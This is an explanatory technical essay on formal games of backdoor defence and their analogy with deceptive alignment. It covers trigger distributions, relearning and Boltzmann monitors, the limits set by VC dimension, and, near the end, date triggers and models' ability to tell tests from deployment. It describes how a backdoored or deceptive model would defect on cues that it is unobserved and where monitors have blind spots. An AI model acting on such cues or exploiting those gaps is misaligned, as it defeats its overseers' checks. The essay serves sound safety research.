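# Ordinary and out-of-distribution triggers in formal games of backdoor defence

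## Backdoors, triggers and the game that defines a defence

A backdoor in a machine learning model is a change that makes the model behave differently on certain inputs and almost identically on the rest. An input that causes the different behaviour is a trigger. Whoever planted the backdoor knows the trigger, but the model's users usually don't, so they can test the model for a long time without noticing anything wrong.

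Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, planted a simple backdoor in language models by adding documents to the training text. Each one contained the opening of an ordinary document, then a fixed trigger string, then random tokens (the word fragments that the models read and write). The trained models wrote normally on ordinary prompts and produced gibberish when the prompt ended with the trigger string. A hundred of these documents were not enough, but 250 worked for every model size they tried, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

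An older example, which most introductions still use, comes from image recognition. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) trained a classifier of US street signs to read a stop sign with a yellow Post-it note on it as a speed-limit sign. Its accuracy on clean images fell by less than 1%. In their scenario, the victim pays someone else to train the network and accepts it if it scores well on held-out test images. None of those images shows a Post-it note, so a good score is no evidence against the backdoor.

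### Defection as a kind of backdoor

A model might acquire something very like a backdoor without an attacker. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues raised this possibility in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) and called it deceptive alignment. A deceptively aligned model has its own objective, understands that training will modify it if it performs badly, and therefore performs well until the threat of modification has gone. They call its later switch to its own objective defection.

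In their toy example, training rewards a robot on a three-by-three grid for reaching corner A, but the robot's learned objective is to reach corner B. It runs five times, and only the first two runs can lead to a modification. If it goes to B in the first run, training replaces its objective and it reaches B only once. If it goes to A in the first two runs, it keeps its objective and reaches B in the remaining three. A robot that knows these rules can therefore reach B more often by going to A during training. It then needs to tell when training has ended, so Hubinger and colleagues expect such a model to look for differences between its training inputs and later ones.

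*Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), turns this resemblance into an explicit correspondence. The unmodified model stands for a model that cooperates everywhere, the backdoored model for a deceptively aligned one, and the trigger for an input on which the deceptively aligned model defects. In both settings, the two models behave alike on typical training inputs and very differently on the triggers.

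In the deceptive case, however, ordinary training produces the backdoor without anyone planting it, so the analogy treats the training process as the attacker. Hilton (2024), in *Backdoors as an Analogy for Deceptive Alignment*, a short talk on the same work, describes this as a worst-case assumption about training. The assumption is attractive because a defence that beats every permitted attacker needs no theory of how training gives rise to deception. But ARC acknowledges that an unrestricted attacker always wins, and any particular restriction that makes defence possible may not hold for real training.

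### The moves of the game

*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) builds a game around one such restriction. The paper appeared the following year at ITCS, a conference on theoretical computer science. The players work within a fixed class of functions, each of which takes a string of n bits and returns 0 or 1. Real models return much more than one bit, but one can think of the game as reading the output one bit at a time.

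1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses a distribution D over inputs and an original function f from the class.
2. A random draw from D fixes the trigger, x*.
3. The attacker looks at x* and chooses a backdoored function f* from the class. It must differ from f at x*, and the probability that it differs from f on a random input from D must be at most ε.
4. A fair coin decides what the defender receives: either f together with a fresh random input x from D, or f* together with x*. The defender must say which.

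The fresh input x that comes with the unaltered function is the innocent input. In symbols, the two conditions in the third move are

Pr[f*(x) ≠ f(x)] ≤ ε for x drawn from D, and f*(x*) ≠ f(x*).

If f* breaks either condition, the attacker forfeits whenever the coin selects f*. The defender has a complete description of the function, not just the ability to query it, and can also draw samples from D together with the function's outputs on them. A class of functions is defendable, for a given ε and confidence, if a single detection method wins with at least that confidence against every attacker. A confidence of one half is trivial because random guessing achieves it.

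The defender's method has to cope with the worst D, the worst f and, for each trigger x*, the worst f*. Only the trigger is drawn at random, from D. A confidence of 99% for this game is therefore partly an average over triggers.

The conditions also require every usable trigger to be individually rare. Since f* and f differ at x*, the probability of x* under D cannot exceed ε. If ε is 0.001 and D is a roll of a fair die, each face has probability 1/6, so no valid f* exists and the attacker always forfeits. With the same ε and D uniform over a million inputs, the attacker may change the output on up to 1,000 of them, including x*. A rare trigger can still be an ordinary input. Most pages of prose are unremarkable, yet almost any full page is unlikely ever to recur word for word.

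### Why the defender gets an input, and why f comes first

Christiano and colleagues ask the defender to detect triggers at run time, by deciding whether a particular input is a trigger once it has arrived. They avoid asking the defender to inspect the model alone and declare it clean or backdoored, because earlier work had used cryptography to plant backdoors that no efficient inspection of the model can find. Run-time detection is often enough. If the attacker gets only one chance to alter the model, a defender who can flag the trigger when it arrives can withhold the model's answer or substitute another. Likewise, the operators of a possibly deceptive model can run a monitor alongside it.

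The order of the first three moves matters. Take inputs of ten bits, of which there are 1,024, and let D be uniform. Let the class contain one function for each input, which "marks" that input by returning 1 on it and 0 on all others. Suppose, against the rules, that the attacker sees x* before choosing f. They choose f to mark x* and f* to mark another input picked at random, in effect removing a backdoor from f to get f*. The two functions differ on only two inputs, which D draws with probability about 0.002. In either case, the defender receives a function that marks one random input, along with a random input that is almost certainly not the marked one. Once the construction allows for the rare case where these two inputs are the same, the cases are exactly alike and the defender can do no better than guess.

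Under the proper order this trick fails, because the attacker must commit to f before x* is drawn. Suppose f marks the input a. Then x* differs from a with probability 1,023/1,024, and in that case the only function in the class that differs from f at x* is the one that marks x*. So the defender can reject whenever the function returns 1 on the input supplied. For both innocent and backdoored pairs, this rule errs only if that input is a, so it wins about 99.9% of the time.

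The example also shows the problem with letting the attacker pick the trigger. The attacker can fix an f that marks a random input a, name a as the trigger, and let f* mark something else, so the defender must guess again. Christiano and colleagues therefore describe the random draw of x*, after f and before f*, as the assumption that breaks the symmetry between the two functions. ARC acknowledges that this assumption is a stand-in for the real asymmetry in deceptive alignment. That asymmetry has to do with the model's internal reasoning, for instance about whether it is still in training, and nobody has a good formal description of it.

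### How much freedom a class gives the attacker

The class of marking functions is about as simple as a class can be. For richer classes, the usual measure of simplicity is the Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, written d here. It is the size of the largest set of inputs that the functions in the class can label in every possible way.

Take the inputs 1 to 10, and consider functions that return 0 below some cutoff and 1 at or above it. These functions can give any single input either label, but no pair of inputs can receive all four labellings, because the smaller can never get 1 while the larger gets 0, so d is 1. If the functions instead return 1 on an interval and 0 outside it, two inputs can receive all four labellings, but three cannot receive 1, 0, 1 in order, so d is 2. For the set of all 1,024 functions on the ten inputs, d is 10. For neural networks, ARC gives the number of parameters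 as a rough guide to d.

Suppose an attacker wants to plant a backdoor in f, where D is uniform on the ten inputs and f has its cutoff at 3. To change the output at 7 from 1 to 0, the attacker has to move the cutoff to 8 or beyond, which also changes the outputs at 3, 4, 5 and 6. The two functions then differ with probability at least 0.5, so any smaller ε rules this trigger out. In the class of all functions, the attacker can change only the output at 7. The two functions then differ with probability 0.1, and the altered function is no more unusual in the class than the original. A larger d allows more changes of this kind. By the main theorem about the game, a defender with unlimited computing power can win with confidence close to 1 precisely when ε is small compared with 1/d.

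### The four roles of D

The game uses the same distribution D in four places, but the concept of a backdoor does not require all four distributions to be the same.

The distribution D determines where f and f* must agree. The bound ε limits disagreement only under D, so if D gives some input probability zero, f* may return anything there without violating the bound, provided the class contains a suitable function. D also supplies both the trigger and the innocent input, and the defender can sample from it. Since the defender holds a full description of the function and can run it on any input, these samples are useful mainly for showing which inputs are ordinary, rather than for their labels.

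In the analogy with deceptive alignment, Christiano and colleagues take D to be the training distribution. This is natural for the agreement role. We would expect training to correct a deceptive model that misbehaved often on training inputs, so it is reasonable to assume that ε is small under the training distribution. Using the training distribution is much less natural for the innocent inputs, because a run-time monitor runs after training and must let through whatever harmless inputs users send then. The defender's samples might be old training data, recent traffic, or both. The choice is hardest to justify for the trigger, which comes from whatever circumstances lead the model to defect.

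Let Q be the distribution of the trigger. In the standard game, Q equals D. If Q can differ from D, the source of the innocent inputs also matters. Suppose D produces only even numbers and Q only odd ones. If innocent inputs still come from D, the defender can win every time by rejecting odd numbers, without examining the function. Such a test, called a novelty detector, flags inputs that are unlike the samples from D and ignores what the model does with them. But if the data have shifted since training, so that harmless inputs in deployment are odd too, the same test flags all of them. Drawing the innocent inputs from Q as well removes the clue, because being odd no longer distinguishes the trigger. We call this the equally novel comparison. Moving the trigger away from D can thus make the defender's task trivial or much harder, depending on whether innocent inputs come from D or Q, a choice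 that doesn't arise in the standard game.

### Measuring how far Q is from D

"Different from D" covers a lot of ground, and three standard notions help to sort it out.

The support of a distribution is the set of inputs to which it gives positive probability. The density ratio bound, w, is a number such that no set of inputs is more than w times as probable under Q as under D. With finitely many inputs, the smallest such w is the largest ratio of Q's probability to D's for any single input. If Q gives positive probability to anything outside the support of D, no finite w exists. The total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that Q and D give to the same set of inputs. It runs from 0, when the distributions are identical, to 1, when their supports do not overlap.

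The table compares three possible trigger distributions with the same D, over four inputs.

| | a | b | c | d | Smallest w | Total variation from D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Moderate shift | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0 | 2.5 | 0.30 |
| Small leak outside the support | 0.49 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.01 | none | 0.01 |
| All probability on one ordinary input | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 0.80 |

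In the row for the moderate shift, input c is 2.5 times as likely as under D and accounts for the whole distance of 0.30. The other two rows show that the size of one measure doesn't determine the size of the other. Moving one percentage point of probability onto an input that D never produces gives a very small total variation distance but no finite w. Putting all the probability on c gives a large distance but a modest w of 5, because D already produced c one time in five.

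Total variation is relevant to novelty because it determines how well anyone can tell whether a single input comes from D or from Q. If a fair coin decides between the two, the best possible guess is right with probability one half plus half the distance, which is 0.65 for the moderate shift and 0.505 for the small leak. The density ratio is relevant to whether a guarantee about D carries over to Q. If a defence fails on a set of inputs with probability 0.001 under D, that set has probability at most 0.0025 under a Q with w equal to 2.5. If there is no finite w, there is no such bound, and Q may concentrate on exactly the inputs where the defence fails.

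### What "in-distribution" can mean

Writers often call triggers in-distribution or out-of-distribution, but these terms have at least three meanings, which the game distinguishes. "In-distribution" can mean that an input was drawn from D, which depends on how the input was chosen. It can mean that the input lies in the support of D, which depends on the input and D. It can also mean that the input looks typical to some detector, which depends on the detector.

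Let D be the distribution of a hundred fair coin flips, restricted to sequences with an even number of heads, and let the detector flag any sequence with fewer than 35 or more than 65 heads. A hundred heads in a row is inside the support and as likely as any other permitted sequence, yet the detector flags it. A jumbled sequence with 51 heads passes the detector, though D could never produce it. Suppose an attacker writes out a jumbled sequence with 50 heads and uses it as a secret password. This sequence is inside the support and passes the detector, but it is not a draw from D because the attacker chose it.

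The password needs particular attention because the guarantee in the standard game depends on x* being drawn from D. A defence can win 99.9% of the time on average over such draws and still lose every time on one particular sequence, because that sequence has almost no weight in the average. The defender's rule for the marking functions had this weakness. It wins about 99.9% of games, but always accepts the backdoored function when the trigger is the marked input a. So the guarantee doesn't cover a particular trigger just because it could have occurred in training or would look normal to anyone who checked.

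The descriptions of deceptive alignment in this literature don't make clear which meaning applies. Christiano and colleagues speak of inputs that are rare during training, which suggests that the inputs have low probability under D but lie inside its support. ARC, in its post on the same results, calls defection triggers out-of-distribution inputs, which could mean that they lie outside the support of D, or only that they are far more probable under some other distribution. On either reading, the trigger need not be a random draw from D. Christiano and colleagues and ARC both acknowledge this, and identify the randomly chosen trigger as the flaw in their analogy.

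## How the main guarantee uses a trigger drawn from ordinary inputs

The main theorem about the game, Theorem 4.1 in the paper by Christiano and colleagues, gives the highest confidence with which any defender can win. For a class of VC dimension d and a disagreement bound ε, this confidence is

max(1/2, 1 − Θ(dε)).

The 1/2 is there because the defender can always guess. Θ(dε) means a quantity between two fixed multiples of dε, both given in the proof. One defence loses at most a fraction 15dε of its games against any attacker. Against any defence, some attacker can force a loss rate of (d − 1)ε/2, or of one half once (d − 1)ε exceeds 1. So defence works when ε is much smaller than 1/d and is no better than guessing when the two are about equal.

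One step in the analysis of the defence relies on the assumption that the trigger is an ordinary input. Identifying that step requires knowing how the defence works.

### Predicting what the original function would return

The defender holds a function f′ and an input x′, without knowing whether the pair is innocent or backdoored. If the defender could work out f(x′), the original function's output on that input, the problem would be solved, since f′(x′) equals f(x′) in an innocent pair and differs from it in a validly backdoored one. The defender has only f′, but f′ agrees with f on nearly all ordinary inputs. The defender can therefore try to relearn f from examples that f′ has labelled:

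1. Draw about 1/(5ε) inputs from D and label them with f′.
2. Using only these labelled examples, predict the output at x′.
3. Repeat both steps many times with fresh samples, counting each prediction as a vote.
4. Reject if more than half of the votes differ from f′(x′), and accept otherwise.

ARC calls this "distillation plus ensembling": training new models on the outputs of the old one, then pooling their answers.

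The method comes from *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* (Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues, 2022). In that paper, an attacker replaces a fraction η of the training examples to make the learner get one test input wrong. Only the attacker knows that input. The learner cuts the n training examples into about 7ηn blocks, trains on each block separately and takes a majority vote. Since the attacker can alter only ηn examples, it can spoil at most about one block in seven. The resulting error is at most a constant times dη, and the paper proves that no learner can improve on this by more than a constant factor. Although the attacker knows the test input, it is still drawn at random from the distribution that produced the clean training data. Christiano and colleagues keep this random draw and use fresh samples in place of the separate blocks.

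The sample size is a compromise. A larger sample gives better predictions, but it is also more likely to include an input on which f* differs from f.

### Contaminated samples and mistaken predictions

Suppose the pair is backdoored, so the labels come from f*. Call a sample contaminated if it contains an input on which f and f* differ. Each draw from D is such an input with probability at most ε, so a sample of 1/(5ε) draws is contaminated with probability at most 1/5. This bound holds for every valid f* and every trigger, wherever the trigger came from, because the samples are always drawn from D.

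Voting limits the effect of contaminated samples. Because the samples are independent, the contaminated share settles at or below 1/5 over many votes. The probability that it reaches 1/4 in r votes is at most e^(−r/200), which is less than 0.00005 for 2,000 votes.

A vote can also be wrong when its sample is clean, because the predictor can still mislabel x*. To bound the probability of this, the proof uses the one-inclusion graph algorithm of Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth as the predictor. Given m − 1 correctly labelled draws from D, the algorithm mislabels a further draw from D with probability at most d/m.

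The cutoff functions, which return 0 below some cutoff and 1 from there on, show where this bound comes from. If the cutoff is 6, five draws from D might give the inputs 2, 4, 5, 8 and 9, with labels 0, 0, 0, 1 and 1. Suppose a learner predicts each label from the other four. An input below a known 0 must be labelled 0, and an input above a known 1 must be labelled 1. If the input lies in the gap between the known 0s and the known 1s, the learner guesses 1. It gets every label right except that of 5, which lies in the gap between 4 and 8. The error rate is therefore one in five, which is d/m with d = 1 and m = 5.

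For a general class, the algorithm lists every labelling of the m inputs that the class allows and links any two that differ at a single input. When one label is hidden and the others don't determine it, the two possible labellings are linked, and the algorithm picks the one it chose in advance for that link. Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth proved that these choices can always be made so that, whichever labelling is true, the algorithm errs on at most d of the m inputs when each label is hidden in turn.

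The proof relies on the trigger being drawn from D when it moves from "at most d of the m inputs" to "probability at most d/m". The trigger and the m − 1 sampled inputs are independent draws from one distribution, so in a shuffled list of all m, the trigger is equally likely to be any of them. *A Characterization of Multiclass Learnability* (2022), a paper on a more general learning problem, states this identity for n + 1 draws from a single distribution. The shuffling argument no longer applies if the trigger comes from somewhere else. In the cutoff example, an attacker who could always use 5 as the trigger would defeat the predictor whenever 5 was missing from the sample.

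The same step requires the attacker to choose f before seeing x*. The bound d/m holds for any fixed f, but an attacker who saw x* first could pick an f for which the predictor gets x* wrong. The attacker can still choose f* after seeing x*, because this part of the proof concerns only what the predictor would do with labels from f.

ARC says that the defence works by using resampling to avoid the randomly chosen trigger, and therefore seems to exploit the flaw in the analogy with deceptive alignment. The proof depends on the random choice more narrowly, for the prediction at x*. Samples from D would usually miss a rare trigger even if the attacker had chosen it by hand, but an attacker who chose the trigger could ruin that prediction. ARC's other worry, that a model learned from scratch may turn out deceptive for the same reasons as the old one, also concerns the prediction at x*, since the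 relearned models might all vote for defection even though every example they learned from was cooperative.

### Why voting cannot repair a bad prediction

All the votes concern the same x*, so if the predictor tends to go wrong there, fresh samples will keep producing the same mistake.

The bound d/m is an average over both samples and inputs, so it can hide a lot of variation. *The One-Inclusion Graph Algorithm is not Always Optimal* (Aden-Ali, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues, 2022) shows how large the variation between samples can be. It considers functions that mark at most one input, a uniform distribution over 2n inputs, and a true function that marks none. It then constructs a version of the algorithm that keeps the optimal average error, up to a constant, but is wrong about half the time after at least one in every 2n + 1 of the possible samples of size n. Voting over many samples largely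 protects a defender from these rare bad samples, but it doesn't give the same protection against rare bad inputs, because the defender receives only one input and has to decide about it.

For bad inputs, the proof therefore uses Markov's inequality, which requires only the average error rate. Suppose predictions from clean samples are wrong 0.5% of the time on average. Then at most 2% of triggers, weighted by their probability under D, can have a quarter or more of these predictions wrong, because a quarter of 2% is already 0.5%. In general the bound is 4d/m.

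No other predictor would improve the average by much. *The One-Inclusion Graph Algorithm is Near-Optimal for the Prediction Model of Learning* (2001) proves that the bound d/m is optimal to within a factor that tends to 1.

### What the bound comes to in numbers

For the majority to be wrong on a backdoored pair, at least a quarter of the samples must be contaminated or at least a quarter of the predictions must be wrong even with clean labels. With enough votes, the probability of that much contamination is negligible, so the defender misses at most a fraction 4d/m of triggers. With an innocent pair there is no contamination, and the majority is wrong with probability at most 2d/m. This bound on false alarms also averages over D, so it covers only innocent inputs that come from D. The coin makes the two cases equally likely, so the defender loses with probability at most 3d/m overall. Since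 m is just over 1/(5ε), this is less than 15dε.

If d = 10⁶ and ε = 10⁻⁹, each vote uses 200 million samples and d/m is 0.5%. The defender therefore raises false alarms on at most 1% of innocent pairs and misses at most 2% of triggers, so the overall loss rate is at most about 1.5%. With 2,000 votes, the defender makes 400 billion draws from D to judge a single input. The next table keeps d at 10⁶ and varies ε.

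| ε | Samples per vote | Defender loses at most | Some attacker can force a loss rate of |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻¹⁰ | 2 billion | 0.15% | 0.005% |
| 10⁻⁹ | 200 million | 1.5% | 0.05% |
| 10⁻⁸ | 20 million | 15% | 0.5% |
| 10⁻⁷ | none (guess) | 50% | 5% |
| 10⁻⁶ | none (guess) | 50% | 50% |

In the first three rows the two loss rates differ by a factor of 30, and the truth lies somewhere between them.

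ARC argues that a deceptively aligned model would fall on the favourable side of the threshold, because training would remove any deception frequent enough to make ε large compared with 1/d. ARC takes d to be the number of parameters and assumes that the amount of training data grows in proportion to it. But this argument doesn't show that ε would be small compared with 1/d. With a million parameters and a million training inputs, a model with ε = 10⁻⁶ would defect about once during training, which might not be enough to remove the behaviour, and in that row of the table the defender can only guess. At ε = 10⁻⁹, even one expected defection would require a billion training inputs, or a thousand per parameter. The argument therefore supports the 1.5% figure only for models trained on a great deal of data relative to d.

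The theorem sets no limit on computing time. The one-inclusion graph algorithm takes exponential time because it searches through the possible choices for the links. Christiano and colleagues show that if some efficient algorithm can learn the class, the defender can use it as the predictor and keep the rest of the procedure. This efficient version uses D in the same way, since the learner's guarantee is again about average error on inputs from D.

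### The same split in the Boltzmann strategy

In an appendix, Christiano and colleagues prove nearly the same result with a defence that doesn't relearn the function. Define the distance between two functions as the probability that they differ on an input from D. The defender starts with a prior distribution over the class and multiplies the prior probability of each function h by

e^(−m × distance between h and f′),

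then rescales the results to sum to 1. This is the Boltzmann posterior around f′. The defender draws a single h from it, accepts if h(x′) = f′(x′), and rejects otherwise. The number m sets how tightly the posterior clusters around f′. If m is too large, h is likely to reproduce the backdoor, and if it is too small, h may have little to do with f.

The first half of the proof shows that the posteriors around f and f* are close. Since f and f* are at most ε apart, replacing one with the other changes the distance to any h by at most ε. The weight of h and the constant that normalises the weights therefore each change by a factor of at most e^(mε), so no function becomes more than e^(2mε) times as probable. When m = 1/ε, this bound is e², or about 7.4. So at any input, including one the attacker has chosen, the chance that h contradicts f is at most 7.4 times as high when the defender starts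 from f* as when the defender starts from f.

The other half concerns accuracy, meaning how often h contradicts f when the defender starts from f itself. The proof bounds this only on average over inputs from D. With a suitable prior, the defender's loss rate is at most a constant times dε log(1/(dε)), which is a logarithmic factor larger than the bound for voting.

The functions that each mark one of 1,024 inputs illustrate the difference between the two halves. Let D be uniform, let the prior be uniform over the class, and let f mark the input a. Any two of these functions differ on two inputs, so let ε = 2/1,024 and m = 512. Every function other than f then gets e⁻¹, or about 0.37, times the weight of f. Together, these 1,023 functions hold 99.7% of the posterior. At an input other than a, h differs from f only if h marks that input, which happens with probability about 0.1%. If the defender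 starts instead from an f* that marks the trigger, the probability that h marks the trigger rises to about 0.27%. This increase is well within the factor of 7.4, and the defender catches the trigger more than 99% of the time.

At a, h contradicts f with probability 99.7%, because a function drawn from the posterior almost never marks a. A bound of 7.4 times 99.7% is useless because it exceeds 100%. The average probability of contradiction over all 1,024 inputs is still only 0.2%, since a is only one of them. If the trigger is a, the defender will almost certainly accept it.

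The defender can partly check how accurate the posterior is in a particular game by measuring how far functions drawn from it are from f′. Christiano and colleagues prove that this gives an upper bound on the corresponding distance around f, again up to a modest factor when mε is small. But distance is an average over D, so a small distance doesn't show that the posterior is accurate at the input in question.

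Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues (2025), in *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning*, defend against data poisoning with a similar exponential weighting, which favours functions that make few errors on the training data. They connect it with differential privacy, the requirement that an algorithm's output hardly change when one training example does. Their results cover data that no function in the class fits perfectly, for which the best achievable excess error is about √(dη) instead of dη, ignoring logarithmic factors. Like Hanneke and colleagues, they let the attacker see the test input but draw it from the same distribution as the clean training data.

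Christiano and colleagues think Boltzmann-style strategies are more promising than voting for catching real backdoors. The defender needs only one draw from the posterior, and might approximate it by randomly perturbing the parameters of f′ instead of training new models. This would save a lot of computation, but the guarantee would still depend on average accuracy over D.

### An attack that reaches the limit

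The attack behind the other half of Theorem 4.1 uses a set of d inputs that the class can label in every possible way. For example, if the class contains all functions on ten inputs, d is 10. With ε set to 0.05, the attacker gives nine inputs a probability of 5% each and the tenth, s, the remaining 55%. The attacker sets f to 0 at s and labels the other nine inputs at random.

If the trigger is one of the nine, the attacker flips only its label. This f* differs from f with probability exactly 5%, so it is valid. A random labelling with one label flipped is still a random labelling, and the trigger has the same distribution as an innocent input, so the defender cannot distinguish the backdoored case from the innocent one. Relearning does not help either, because the labels of the other inputs carry no information about the trigger's original label. If the trigger is s, the attacker has no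 valid move and forfeits.

The defender's best policy is to accept whenever the input is s and guess otherwise. This wins 55% of games outright and half of the remaining 45%, or 77.5% in all. The same calculation for general d and ε gives a loss rate of (d − 1)ε/2. The attacker must commit to a single f, but this doesn't change the bound, because a defence that wins 77.5% of the time on average over the random labellings must do no better than that on at least one of them.

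The trigger in this attack is an ordinary input, so assuming that Q equals D is not enough to make defence possible. The defender also needs ε to be small compared with 1/d.

### Why the attacker cannot simply fix the trigger

The attacker chooses D, but they cannot choose the trigger by putting all of the probability on one input t. In that case, f* would differ from f with probability 1, so no valid f* would exist, and a defender who accepts everything would win every game.

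Spreading the probability over many triggers doesn't get around this. No usable trigger has probability above ε, so an attacker who wants a particular one gets it in at most a fraction ε of games. An attacker who prepares a list of usable triggers needs at least 1/(2ε) entries for an even chance that the trigger drawn is on it. For ε = 10⁻⁹, that is 500 million triggers, and the attacker needs a valid f* for each.

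The same limit applies to blind spots, the inputs that the defence gets wrong. An attacker who knows the defender's method may know which inputs these are, such as the input a in the marking example. The attacker wants D to produce a blind spot often, but cannot use one whose probability under D exceeds ε. Together, the blind spots of the voting defence have probability at most about 20dε under D, or 2% when d = 10⁶ and ε = 10⁻⁹. Both limits hold only because the trigger is drawn from the same distribution that is used to measure disagreement. When the trigger is drawn from a different distribution Q, the attacker can make a blind spot common under Q while keeping its probability under D no higher than ε.

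## Whether dates, deployment cues and new situations lie outside the training distribution

The theorem cannot establish whether real triggers come from D or from some other distribution. The two published accounts of the game differ in how they describe triggers and in what sets off defection. ARC calls triggers "out-of-distribution" and has the model defect when it sees clues that it has left its training environment, while Christiano and colleagues call them "rare during training" and have it defect when subtle cues that it is in training are missing.

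A model that defects only when it detects signs of deployment may never defect in training, because training inputs need not contain any. But a model that defects unless it detects signs of training will defect on every training input that lacks them. If one training input in 10,000 lacks them, the model defects with probability 10⁻⁴ under D, which is 100,000 times an ε of 10⁻⁹. Training would probably correct this long before deployment unless the model could find a cue in almost every training input, which seems easier for stylised tasks than for varied ones.

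### The flaw in the analogy and the shift in distribution

Both accounts attribute the flaw in the analogy to the random choice of trigger, not to a difference between distributions. Nothing ensures that training works for a random trigger. As Christiano and colleagues point out, a deceptive model's behaviour has to arise from its architecture and training data. ARC suggests giving the attacker more influence over the choice of trigger.

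*Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2025) defines a distribution shift as a difference between training and use in the joint distribution of inputs and correct outputs. In one of its examples, a classifier learns to recognise chairs and bikes in photographs and then has to recognise them in paintings. The inputs change, but the right answer for any given input stays the same. Replacing D with Q in the backdoor game is a shift of this type, because f is the same function throughout. It differs from the paintings example in that nobody chose the paintings by looking for the classifier's mistakes.

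A trigger drawn at random from D can be a bad assumption even when deployment inputs follow D exactly. Let E be the set of inputs on which f* differs from f. In the game, x* is drawn first, and the attacker then chooses f* so that E contains it. In a trained model, E already exists, and the triggers are the deployment inputs that fall in it. Suppose that D is uniform over a million inputs and E contains 1,000 of them. Each input in E is then 1,000 times as likely among the triggers as under D. In general, the total variation distance between the actual triggers and D is at least 1 − ε, which is close to the maximum of 1 when ε is small.

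Assuming a random trigger therefore means assuming something about where training puts E. If E were equally likely to form around any ordinary input, the trigger would be a draw from D on average over the models that training might have produced, and the guarantee would hold on that average. If training tends to put E where the defence predicts badly, the guarantee fails, even though every trigger is an ordinary input and deployment looks just like training. A shift in deployment changes how often inputs from E appear without changing E itself.

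### Absent, rare and common events

For language models, it is more useful to ask whether the event that the model responds to occurred in training than whether the whole input did, since hardly any long input recurs, harmless or not. Such an event might be that the input contains good evidence that the year is 2032. An event is absent if it has probability zero under D, rare if its probability is positive but at most ε, and common if its probability exceeds ε. A model that defected on every occurrence of a common event would violate the disagreement bound, but a common event can still be part of a rarer combination.

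Training data cannot always show whether an event has zero probability or is just rare. If an event never occurs in N independent training inputs, its probability is below about 3/N with 95% confidence, so a billion inputs without it are consistent with any probability from zero to about three in a billion. The difference matters because a density ratio bound can be finite, though perhaps enormous, only if the trigger has nonzero probability in the training distribution.

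Whether a trigger lies outside the training distribution D also depends on which stage of training D describes. A language model first learns to predict a large amount of text, and developers then train it on tasks by rewarding good answers. Defection concerns behaviour on tasks, so the distribution of tasks seems the better choice for D. An expression that is common in the text may be rare or absent in the tasks.

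The triggers that people usually have in mind then sort roughly as follows.

| Event that sets off defection | In training | In deployment |
|---|---|---|
| The string "2032" appears | Probably common | Common |
| The input claims that the year is 2032 | Rare or common | Common from 2032 |
| Many consistent signs of events after training | Absent or rare | Common as time passes |
| A real person is asking | Common if developers train on real conversations | Common |
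| Live tools return results that fit together | Depends on the training environments | Common when models act through tools |
| The input passes a check that is very hard to satisfy | Rare, with a probability too small to matter | As frequent as someone chooses |
| An opportunity arises that no training environment offered | Absent | Unknown |

### Dates after the end of training

In *Low probability estimation*, a talk on estimating the chance of very rare failures, Hilton (2025) gives the example of a model that works out the current year from its input. It behaves exactly as its developers want until 2032, when it starts doing something completely different.

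How unusual this trigger is depends on how much evidence the model requires. The simplest rule would respond to the string "2032", but that string appears in mortgage tables, climate projections and science fiction. If one training task in 100,000 contains it, the rule fires with probability 10⁻⁵, far above an ε of 10⁻⁹. A rule that responds to any claim that the year is 2032 fires less often, but still fires on role play and tests with altered dates. A rule that requires many independent, consistent signs might never fire in training. Training would therefore tend to correct the crude date triggers and leave those that require evidence absent from the training data.

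Hilton doubts that testers could supply this evidence by changing the dates on newspaper articles, because an intelligent model would probably notice inconsistencies and conclude that someone was testing it. But a model trained before 2032 knows no more than the testers about who will be president that year. It can only check whether the evidence is coherent and plausible, so a good enough forgery could pass. Hilton suggests randomising the details that testers cannot fill in convincingly, in the hope that some of the documents will convince the model.

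Suppose the model makes three independent checks, and a random forgery passes each with probability 1/100. One forgery in a million then passes all three. If one training input in 10,000 were such a forgery, convincing evidence that the year is 2032 would have probability 10⁻¹⁰ under D. The trigger would be rare under D rather than absent from it, and a model that defected on it would still stay within a limit of ε = 10⁻⁹.

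This is still very different from a random draw from D. Once 2032 arrives, a large share of emails, news reports and files will contain evidence of the year, so an event with probability 10⁻¹⁰ in training will become common in everyday use. Hilton cites such increases as the main reason to study failures that a tester would probably miss in a billion runs. A cooperative model would receive the same dated inputs that year, so the dates would not help a defender tell which model was running. Date triggers therefore call for the equally novel comparison, in which innocent inputs also come from Q.

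### How well models tell tests from deployment

Deployment cues are easier to study because researchers can prompt current models to identify them. Most of this work compares tests with deployment, as a stand-in for comparing training with deployment. The substitution is reasonable where tests and training tasks share features, such as invented scenarios and automatic scoring.

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 746 transcripts to classify, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. They asked up to five questions about each transcript, such as whether it came from a benchmark or a production setting, and used a fifth of the data to select the best questions for each model. A transcript's score was the share of questions on which the model classified it as a test. Their main measure, AUROC, is the probability that a random test transcript scores higher than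 a random deployment transcript, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model did best in each of the three commercial families.

These figures imply a minimum total variation distance between the two collections of transcripts. At any cutoff, the share of tests above it can exceed the share of deployment transcripts above it by at most this distance, which limits the AUROC. Ignoring sampling error, an AUROC of A requires a distance of at least 1 − √(2(1 − A)), which is about 0.53 for the best model and 0.31 for the weakest. The collections clearly differ, but the scores don't show that their supports are separate.

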